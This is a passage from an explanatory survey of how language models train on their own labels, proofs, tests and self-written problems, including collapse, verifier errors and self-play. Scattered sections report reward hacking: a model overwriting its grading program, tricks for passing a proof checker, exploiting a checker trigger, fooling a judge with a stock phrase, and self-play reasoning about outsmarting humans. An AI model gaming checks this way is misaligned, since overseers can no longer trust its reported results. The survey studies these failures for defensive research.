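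He and colleagues also assembled 32 problems on which the model's most popular answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet the model had not collapsed and its accuracy on separate competition problems had risen. The gain can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems. Training plausibly made the model more consistent in how it reasons or presents an answer. If so, some of the early gains from intrinsic rewards come from better use of existing ability, and a developer shouldn't expect them to continue.

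The figures of 128 and 512 are not general limits. Shafayat and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model for ten passes over the 919 AIME problems without a collapse. Three passes over the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, did not cause one either. They selected these problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. Accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. However, the reward quickly approached its maximum, leaving little to learn from, and the researchers warn that a longer run could still collapse. The safe size of a training set therefore seems to depend on the model, the difficulty of the problems and the length of training.

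A closed loop can also work in test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer without seeing their solutions. Shafayat and colleagues did this with 30 problems from AIME 2024, and He and colleagues with 40 competition problems, and neither run collapsed. But Shafayat and colleagues found only a limited gain over a majority vote of the original model's answers. This fits the sharpening theorem, in which training mainly makes a single answer as good as the vote. If a user has a fixed set of questions and can generate 32 answers to each, voting provides most of the benefit without changing the weights.

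He et al. call test-time training a safe application, meaning that accuracy doesn't collapse. Their tests measured accuracy in mathematics, not unwanted behaviour, so the results are evidence only of reliability.

Larger runs need a way to stop in time. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, roughly 170 problems, and used the true answers to find the training step where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. A small labelled set can therefore show when to stop a much larger unlabelled run, but someone still has to supply the labels, and mathematics problems can only show when to stop for mathematics.

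### Can a model's own labels stay reliable?

One obvious approach is to break the feedback between the model and its labels. Shafayat and colleagues did this by having the original model vote once on every DAPO problem before training, then keeping those answers as permanent labels. Training became much more stable and reached accuracy comparable to voting again at each step. However, the labels can't improve as the model does.

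Fixed labels alone are not enough to keep training stable. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and updated the model 1,024 times using only those outputs. The model reached full agreement, but its accuracy on all three test competitions fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues let their model keep writing new solutions, which may explain why its training remained stable.

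Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise called Co-rewarding. In its main version, a slowly changing copy of the model votes on the labels. After each step, the copy's weights move slightly towards those of the model in training:

copy ← *α* × copy + (1 − *α*) × current model

The value of *α* rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the copy closes 1% of its distance to the current model per step at first and eventually only 0.01%. If the current model starts answering "0" to everything, the copy still votes for the earlier answers. The "0" answers then earn almost no reward unless they continue long enough to change the copy too.

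Another version has a separate model rephrase each question. An answer to one wording then earns a reward only if it matches the majority answer to the other. A third version combines rephrasing with the slow copy.

The slow copy prevented collapse on both MATH and DAPO-14k, an English subset of DAPO, for as long as the experiments ran. Rephrasing alone prevented collapse on MATH but not on DAPO-14k. When the researchers froze the copy, its labels hardly improved during training and the final model was less accurate, so the slow updates appear to help.

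These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, when it trained on DAPO-14k. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority voting | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Co-rewarding with the slow copy | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Co-rewarding with the slow copy and rephrasing | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
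| True answers | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that on GSM8K, Co-rewarding beat training on true answers, but they also suggest that these grade-school problems are easy enough for the model to solve with abilities it already had. Competition problems are a better test of whether self-generated labels can replace true ones, and Co-rewarding scored about seven points below training on true answers there. Avoiding collapse helps, but it doesn't give the model the right answers to problems it consistently gets wrong.

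The experiments also don't show whether Co-rewarding prevents collapse or only delays it. The published training curves end at around 300 steps of 128 problems each, or about 38,000 problems counting repeats. Ordinary majority voting had collapsed by then in the same experiments, so training with the slow copy clearly lasted longer. But the most stable run by He and colleagues covered about 64,000 problems before it failed. A model trained with Co-rewarding could also still earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem, if the slow copy eventually learned to do the same. A convincing test would need much longer runs and models with more than 8 billion weights, the largest size Zhang and colleagues tested.

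The two versions with rephrasing also depend on Qwen3-32B, a larger model that writes the alternative questions, so only the version that uses just the slow copy is a fully closed loop. Zhang and colleagues report that Co-rewarding preserves a model's general ability to follow instructions, and this was true of Qwen3-8B-Base. But the instruction-following score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-weight model from Meta, fell from 57.3% to 51.9% after training with the slow copy on DAPO-14k. Training with true answers instead also lowered the score, to 53.1%, so self-generated labels were not the only cause.

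## How much does an outside check, such as a proof checker or a test suite, add?

An outside check bases the reward on something independent of the model, so the model can't get a high reward just by giving the same answer every time. A model that answers "1" to every problem would get full reward under majority voting but almost none when graded against an answer key. An outside check can also correct mistakes that the model makes consistently, which majority voting reinforces.

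A program that evaluates arithmetic, runs code or checks a proof applies the same rules throughout training, but it may become less reliable as the model improves. A better model produces different outputs, and some of them may get past a check that worked well on the old ones. He et al. argue, however, that such a program stays equally reliable however capable the model becomes. The drop in reliability can be large when the verifier is a language model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a model that judged answers without an answer key. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

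### What a pass establishes

Checks differ in how much they settle. This table ranks them from the most conclusive to the least.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | The statement may not express the intended problem |
| Exact numerical answer | The final answer matches the key | The reasoning may be flawed, or the key may be wrong |
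| Unit tests | The program gives the right output on the tested inputs | It may fail on other inputs |
| Simulation | The design works in the simulated world | The simulation may leave out something important |
| A model grading against written criteria | The grading model considers the criteria met | The grader may be mistaken or easy to fool, and the criteria may be poor |
| Human preference | A person liked this output better than another | The output may be more persuasive without being more correct |

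A check ranks higher if its approval is more informative, even if it makes more mistakes overall. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare mathematical answers are almost always right when they approve one, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Unit tests usually make the opposite mistake and approve wrong programs, and many language models also tend to approve wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model approved 33.6% of the wrong answers, while a rule-based checker approved none.

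A checker's details can matter more than its type. One mathematics checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

### AlphaProof: learning from a proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A complete Lean proof contains every logical step from the axioms to the conclusion. A program called the kernel checks that these steps are valid and prove the stated theorem. People usually generate steps using tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this expression". A badly chosen tactic can waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

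*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. Its neural network, which has 3 billion weights, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search program uses both to explore possible proofs. The network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps written by people, then trained itself in a loop.

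1. A program chose a formal statement and randomly asked for a proof or a disproof.
2. AlphaProof searched for one, and Lean ran each tactic and returned either the new state of the proof or an error. Each tactic cost one point, so shorter proofs scored higher.
3. If Lean verified a complete proof or disproof, its steps became training material. Failed attempts did not.
4. The network trained on a mixture of 90% self-generated steps and 10% human ones.

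The main bottleneck was the supply of problems. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, making several attempts at each. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, 60% of the translations were correct. The errors did less harm than this rate suggests, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and a verified proof of it is still an example of valid reasoning.

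AlphaProof's success rate on held-out problems kept improving during this training, without the rise and fall seen with intrinsic rewards. The training used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Test-time training also worked better with Lean checking the results than it had with majority voting. On past IMO problems other than geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% when it searched for 12 chip-hours per problem and 58.3% when it first trained on variants of each problem, although the second approach took 500 chip-days per problem.

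At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of test-time training. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. The proof checker replaced human graders, but experts still translated the contest problems into Lean by hand and made sure the translations were correct.

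By 2026, a general-purpose model could do much better than AlphaProof. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, connected Anthropic's Fable 5 model to Lean and let it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. Without further training, the system proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formal problems from a university competition, and all six problems of the 2026 IMO. AlphaProof's best result on its held-out part of PutnamBench was 56.1%. According to Logical Intelligence's product page, *Aleph prover*, the company's system had solved all 672 by August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 each. Another company, Axiom, reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that its prover solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam exam, eight of them within the exam time.

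The result from Ganguly and colleagues is strong evidence that a capable model can make good use of Lean. They didn't train the model, so the result doesn't show that training on Lean's verdicts produced this ability. AlphaProof remains the better evidence on self-training. Ganguly and colleagues also built a set of tasks that could provide training rewards, each requiring the system to prove or refute a statement about a real program. The model proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, so a model trained on these tasks would still have plenty to learn.

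They also describe how a model can cheat a proof checker if it can edit the whole file. It can weaken the theorem, use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or add a false axiom. Their system therefore locks the theorem statement, rejects placeholders and allows only approved axioms. AlphaProof's final check also confirms that each proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the checker

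Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade such proofs instead. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier then learned to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. Its reward for the score was

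*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier could still earn full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it invented the flaws it reported. So the researchers had experts grade the verifier's reports too, and trained a meta-verifier on those grades to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a correct score with invented flaws no longer earned full reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although these figures came from the meta-verifier itself.

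The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own work:

*R* = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

If the verifier scores a proof at 0 and the model has called it perfect, the model gets no reward. If the model instead says that the proof is fundamentally flawed and correctly explains why, it gets a reward of 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. This scoring therefore rewards the model for admitting an error, and more for fixing it.

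As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. To produce them, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and used several meta-verifications to check any flaws it reported. A proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or a 1 if no run found a genuine flaw. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

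This verifier is much less independent than Lean. The proof writer started from the verifier's weights in each round, and later verifiers started from a model that could both write and verify proofs. If the writer and verifier miss the same kind of error, a flawed proof can receive a score of 1, and the next verifier then learns from the automatic labels to approve the same flaw.

The best evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale comes from human experts, who graded the final model's contest proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but its own verifier graded those proofs, so that comparison is less convincing.

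### Countdown: when checking is easy

He and colleagues tested an even less independent check, in which a model checks its own arithmetic. In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 2, 5 and 7 as (5 + 7) × 2. The model may need many attempts to find the expression, but it can check it with one short calculation.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such problems. Each model wrote an expression, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct, and this verdict was used as the reward. Reward accuracy (the share of verdicts that were right) dipped at about step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true reward rose throughout. Training on this reward made both models more accurate at the task than training on a confidence reward did.

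He and colleagues interpret the dip as the model trying to exploit its verifier, and the recovery as a sign that it was learning to solve the problems. They classify the reward as external because the rules of arithmetic settle whether an expression is correct. However, the model does the arithmetic, so the reward is not external in the stricter sense of being independent of the model's beliefs. The 1.7-billion-weight base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions improved with both. He and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. In practice, a developer would use a calculator, which takes almost no compute and would avoid the dip.

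### Why wrong approvals matter most on hard problems

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and a model answers a set of hard problems correctly in 1% of its attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker would accept all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers would be right. On problems that the model solves half the time, 98% of the accepted answers would be right.

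More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers to the approved set in the same proportion. A stricter checker might help. If it rejected half of the 100 right answers and all of the wrong ones, the 50 left to train on would all be right. Self-training can improve a model most on the hardest problems, so there it is usually worth losing some right answers to keep out wrong ones.

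The effect of further training depends on whether the checker's errors are random or persistent. If they are random, a wrong answer that passes once will fail 98% of the time when the model tries it again, so right answers earn far more reward over many attempts. But if the checker always approves the same wrong answers, training doesn't penalize them.

### How much error training can tolerate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the effect of random errors mathematically. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers, and let *d* be the fraction of right answers the checker approves minus the fraction of wrong answers it approves. Then *p* changes during training at the rate

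−*η* × (*d*/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here *η* sets the speed of learning, and *σ* measures how much the rewards vary. If *d* is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If *d* is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if *d* is negative, it gets worse. The checker in the last example has a *d* of 0.98, so if its errors were random, training would be nearly as fast as with a perfect checker.

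Experiments partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), random errors in up to 20% of the rewards lowered the score of a programming model with 8 billion weights by less than one percentage point, and errors in 30% lowered it by about two. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although *d* was still 0.4, for which the equation predicts only slower learning. The kind of error matters too. Reversing just 10% of the rewards answer by answer, instead of for all the answers to a question together, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. There is therefore no general figure for an acceptable error rate.

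Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some earlier claims that models tolerate wrong labels came from faulty data, in which many of the supposedly wrong labels were right. After they corrected the data, a model trained only on wrong labels did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on correct labels. Real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% when models had to turn questions into database queries. These results don't contradict the finding that models tolerate random errors, because a wrong label stays wrong every time the model sees the question.

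The worst checker errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which researchers made the checker approve wrong answers containing the word "python". After training, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the fault worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A checker's error rate before training can be misleading, because few early answers may contain the trigger, but nearly all may contain it once the model finds it.

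A checker's wrong rejections are easier to repair than its wrong acceptances. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to re-examine answers that a fast rule-based checker rejects. The results are used to estimate how often the checker wrongly rejects answers, and the training procedure corrects for that rate. However, the language model may also accept some wrong answers.

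### Incomplete tests

Some wrong programs pass their unit tests because the tests can't cover every input. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero and replace it whenever it meets a larger number. It passes any test that uses a list of positive numbers, but it returns zero for a list of negative ones.

Such gaps exist even in carefully screened tests. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real software problems that human reviewers checked for quality. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker searched for repairs known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems. New tests written by a language model were often defective too, and 61.9% of them rejected the known correct repair.

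*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how incomplete tests affect a model in training. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 short problems, one using the original tests (about three per problem) and the other using a separate set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. But on held-out problems, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points better, and the analysis makes a difference of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

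This was true even though the original tests made real mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which they had rewarded a program that failed the larger set, and about half of those programs were truly wrong. But the share of wrong programs hardly changed during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. The wrong programs also varied a lot and showed no signs of deliberate cheating, so there was probably no general trick to learn. The result held in two other model families. However, all three models were small and trained for only 400 steps on short problems, so the result may not apply to a stronger model that can search for gaps in a large test suite.

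Zhang also shows that a developer can find weak spots in the tests before training begins. The model first wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count closely predicted where wrong rewards would occur during training.

Better tests don't help if the model can change them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could overwrite the program that graded it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Models that learn to cheat on tests can also develop unwanted behaviour in unrelated tasks, so the model should not be able to change the grading program.

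### Formal statements that miss the point

A formal proof can cover the inputs that a test suite misses, but it guarantees only the property that was stated. Suppose a developer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

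Mistakes like this are common. An audit of five formal benchmarks, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which makes a prover look better than it is, and others were impossible to prove. Such errors do limited harm when the aim is to teach a model to write valid proofs, as AlphaProof shows. They matter much more when someone wants to rely on the result, such as a proof that a program is safe to run.

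Ganguly and colleagues use a partial safeguard in which one AI agent writes the statement before another tries to prove it, so the prover can't choose something easier. The writer also has to say whether the statement should be true or false, and if the prover shows the opposite, there is a mistake somewhere. This can catch a statement with a missing condition, but not the sorting statement, which is true but too weak.

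### Where there is no such check

No program can determine whether medical advice is wise, an essay is good or a research question is worth pursuing. Even in science, where many questions have definite answers, the rule-based checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Developers therefore often use language models that grade against written criteria, but these can be easy to fool. Some approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run, the model learned that its judge gave high marks to a typical opening phrase, and 94% of its outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

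Using several judges helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined votes of nine leading models were only about as useful as two independent votes.

Existing text is another outside source of rewards. Some methods described by He and colleagues hide the next word of a document and reward a model for predicting it. Others turn questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice problems. Neither approach needs new human labels. But a good new essay or treatment plan doesn't have to match any existing text, so these methods can't replace a judge of quality.

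## Can a model also write its own problems and training data?

In most of the loops described so far, people supplied the problems and the model supplied the answers. A model can also write its own problems, and several models have improved this way for a few rounds without any human examples. But a model mostly writes material it already handles well, so training it only on that material can gradually narrow what it can do.

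### Model collapse

Model collapse, the decline of models trained on earlier models' outputs, tends to affect rare cases first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 1,000 sentences to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a model trained only on those sentences can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any later model in the chain. A topic mentioned in one sentence in 100 almost certainly survives the same round. Errors also compound, because each model reproduces its predecessor's mistakes and adds some of its own.

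Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this. Later models lost rare content and predicted real text less well. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in the training set.

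Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't have to throw away their real data. They compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding to it. Let *c* be the error of a linear regression trained once on the real data. If each generation's outputs replace the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *nc*. If they join a growing collection that includes the real data, the error is at most

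*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

This never exceeds 1.65*c*, however large *n* becomes. After ten generations, the error is 10*c* with replacement and at most 1.55*c* with accumulation. By then the newest outputs are a tenth of the collection, so their random errors have little influence.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), however, shows that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even 1%, adding more data can eventually stop helping. Similarly, if you estimate people's average height and 1% of the measurements come from a ruler that reads 10 cm too high, the estimate ends up 0.1 cm too high, no matter how many people you measure.

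The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that errors need not grow without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that a bounded error can still persist even with more of the same data. Keeping the real data is therefore a good safeguard against runaway decline, but the synthetic data can still do harm.

### What disappears first

The linear regression that Wu and colleagues analysed, in which self-training first removes noise and then erodes the true pattern, also suggests what a loop will lose. After *t* rounds, the fraction of the true pattern that remains is

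(*s*/(*s* + *τ*))<sup>*t*+1</sup>

Here *s* measures how strongly the pattern stands out in the data, and *τ* is the number of unknowns per training example, minus one. With two unknowns per example, *τ* is 1, and the squared error inherited from noise in the original data halves each round, leaving 3% after five rounds. Over those rounds, a strong pattern with *s* = 25 keeps 79% of its size, but a weak one with *s* = 2 keeps only 9%.

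Language models are much more complicated, and rarity may not be the main reason they lose a feature of language. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights each wrote 3,000 short texts, trained on them, and repeated this ten times, with no filter and no human text. In the output of GPT-2, the smallest model, words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency. Question marks fell by 92%, and passives and subjunctives fell by more than half.

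Some common measures of complexity rose at the same time. For example, the average depth of a sentence's grammatical structure increased by 45%. GPT-2 also became much better at predicting its own text. A developer who tracked only these numbers could mistake the decline for progress.

Liu argues that features disappear mainly because they need more grammatical structure. Across the five models, structural depth correlated with the rate of decline at 0.54, compared with 0.23 for frequency. This pattern did not appear when the models were trained on human text instead. However, the study covers only 17 features, and the correlation was not statistically significant for GPT-2 alone. Exclamation marks, which need no grammatical structure, fell by 99%. Liu attributes this to their low starting frequency, so rarity seems to matter in some cases.

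### Filtering changes the result

None of these loops checks the outputs before training on them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues added a verifier that discards bad outputs or picks the best of several. They tested this on a network that computes properties of matrices and on language models that summarise news. The models collapsed on both tasks without selection, and selection could prevent this. An imperfect verifier could work if it told good outputs from bad ones well enough.

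This fits the earlier arithmetic of the generation-verification gap, in which a useful verifier raises the odds that an answer is correct. Where the data comes from matters less than whether something filters out the mistakes. But even a good filter can't restore rare cases that the model has stopped producing.

### Problems of middling difficulty

In proposer-solver self-play, one copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, tries to solve them. Training updates both copies, and in some systems they share weights. The solver's reward depends on its answers, and the proposer's reward depends on how difficult its problems are for the solver. Difficulty matters because the solver learns little from a problem it always or never gets right.

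Three well-known systems calculate that reward differently. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give the proposer one minus the solver's success rate, unless the solver always succeeds or always fails, in which case the reward is zero. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common one. This reward peaks when exactly half of them match. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, simply give 1 if some of the answers agree and 0 if all or none do.

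The table shows the reward the proposer would get for a problem that the solver attempts ten times, before any penalties for repetition or bad formatting. "Correct" means judged correct by the system's own check, which in the last two columns is a majority vote.

| "Correct" attempts out of ten | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | cannot occur |
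| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A split vote suggests that a question is hard, but also that the winning answer may be wrong. R-Zero therefore rewards its proposer most for questions whose labels are doubtful. With an outside check, problems can become harder without their answers becoming less certain.

### Absolute Zero: running code supplies the answers

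Every problem in Absolute Zero concerns a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The proposer doesn't need to know any answers, because running the program produces the output. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the results differ. They also block software packages that could damage the system running the programs.

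The loop started with a single program that returns its input unchanged. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion weights, averaged 50.4% on separate tests of code and mathematics, up from 40.2%. The best comparable model trained on human-collected problems averaged 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 23.9% to 39.1% although the model had practised only on code. Several models trained on human mathematics problems still did better in mathematics, the best of them reaching 45.8%, so self-written code problems did not replace practice in the subject itself.

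Training the proposer helped less than showing it examples of earlier problems. In tests with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average score by 1.4 points, while withholding the examples lowered it by 3.0 points, perhaps because the examples helped the proposer write problems unlike the earlier ones. In this system, variety may matter more than precisely adjusted difficulty.

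While training Llama-3.1-8B in the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues also found some worrying passages in its written reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment". A few such passages don't establish that the model had a lasting goal, or that self-play caused the passages. They do show that developers can't learn about a model's reasoning by checking only program outputs, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such self-play loops still need oversight.

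### When votes supply the answers

In Self-Questioning Language Models, a model writes its own problems from only a prompt that names a topic. For arithmetic and algebra, the labels come from majority voting. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. However, when Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting, the scores still rose to 83% and 55%. Most of the gain on linear equations may therefore have little to do with better algebra.

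For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem. Accuracy on 123 competition problems rose from 32% to 39%. This check also runs code, but the model has to work out the expected results itself, whereas Absolute Zero gets them by running code, so the model's tests can be wrong.

R-Zero trains the proposer and solver in turns. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver answers each ten times. The loop keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers agree, then trains the solver on the majority answer. This removes questions that are too easy and questions that are probably faulty because the answers are so scattered.

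After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6% to 49.1%. With an untrained proposer the average was 45.0%, so training the proposer seems to have mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. Two models derived from Llama gained less, 2 to 3 points. Huang and colleagues also tried following R-Zero with training on labelled problems, and the 4-billion-weight model scored up to 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone.

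In the same paper's comparisons, R-Zero slightly outperformed Absolute Zero on mathematics, which shows that doubtful labels don't prevent early gains. The result isn't good evidence that votes are better than running code, because R-Zero was trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programs.

### The labels get worse

Huang and colleagues checked how reliable the votes were by having GPT-4o, a stronger model, judge the labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions also got harder. The first-round solver correctly answered 59% of the first-round questions but only 47% of the third-round ones.

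GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so the percentages are uncertain. But *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports a similar decline with answers that people had verified. When the proposer could choose questions freely, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, and the solver's test scores peaked in the third. A version that recorded the causes of the solver's errors and aimed new questions at them kept improving until the fifth round, then declined.

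In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled a fixed pool of existing problems, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. The method differs from R-Zero in other ways too, but the result supports the idea that R-Zero's labels get worse because its questions keep moving to the limit of what the solver can do.

In the R-Zero experiments, the 4-billion-weight model's average fell to 46.5% in the fourth round. The 15-round run that Wang and colleagues analysed held up for longer but eventually declined too.

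The choice of which problems to admit may matter more than the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse*. A strict filter on the proposer's tasks kept training stable with every reward they tried, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the filter, no reward they tried kept it stable. When the solver learned from self-agreement, giving the proposer access to true answers sped up collapse. Pu and colleagues explain that this concentrated training on clean tasks, where the solver could most quickly learn to agree with itself for the wrong reasons. A developer therefore can't assume that giving one part of a loop better information makes the loop safer.

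### What a little human data buys

R-Zero's questions get worse during training, as do its labels. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that the variety of the questions fell by more than 40% within 50 training steps. Variety then seemed to recover, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more different word pairs. The questions also became harder mainly by becoming longer, and both this and the apparent recovery in variety are forms of reward hacking by the proposer.

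An alternative, R-Few, adds roughly 2,300 to 11,600 examples, or 1% to 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer sees up to five of these examples before writing a question. The solver trains on both human and self-written questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. With this method, question length and variety stayed stable.

A text corpus can also supply outside material. In SPICE, a 2025 system, the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in it, so the label comes from the text instead of a vote. These are average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, for models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

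| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human data, the larger model slightly outperformed one trained on all of it, but the smaller model remained 3.6 points behind. Yu and colleagues took the SPICE scores from another paper, so we can't tell from their table whether a corpus or a few human examples help more. Using either one raised scores by 1.4 to 3.2 points over R-Zero. The stability may matter more than the higher scores, and the examples also give developers some control over what the model learns. Examples from one subject generally helped most in that subject, though mathematics examples helped across a wider range of subjects.

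The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes SCOPE, which extends the corpus method to open-ended tasks. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes questions from documents, and a frozen copy of the original model writes the marking criteria and grades the solver's answers. Like fixed labels, the frozen grader can't drift along with the solver, but it can't improve either. According to the survey, documents help because they introduce subjects the proposer would not have come up with by itself.

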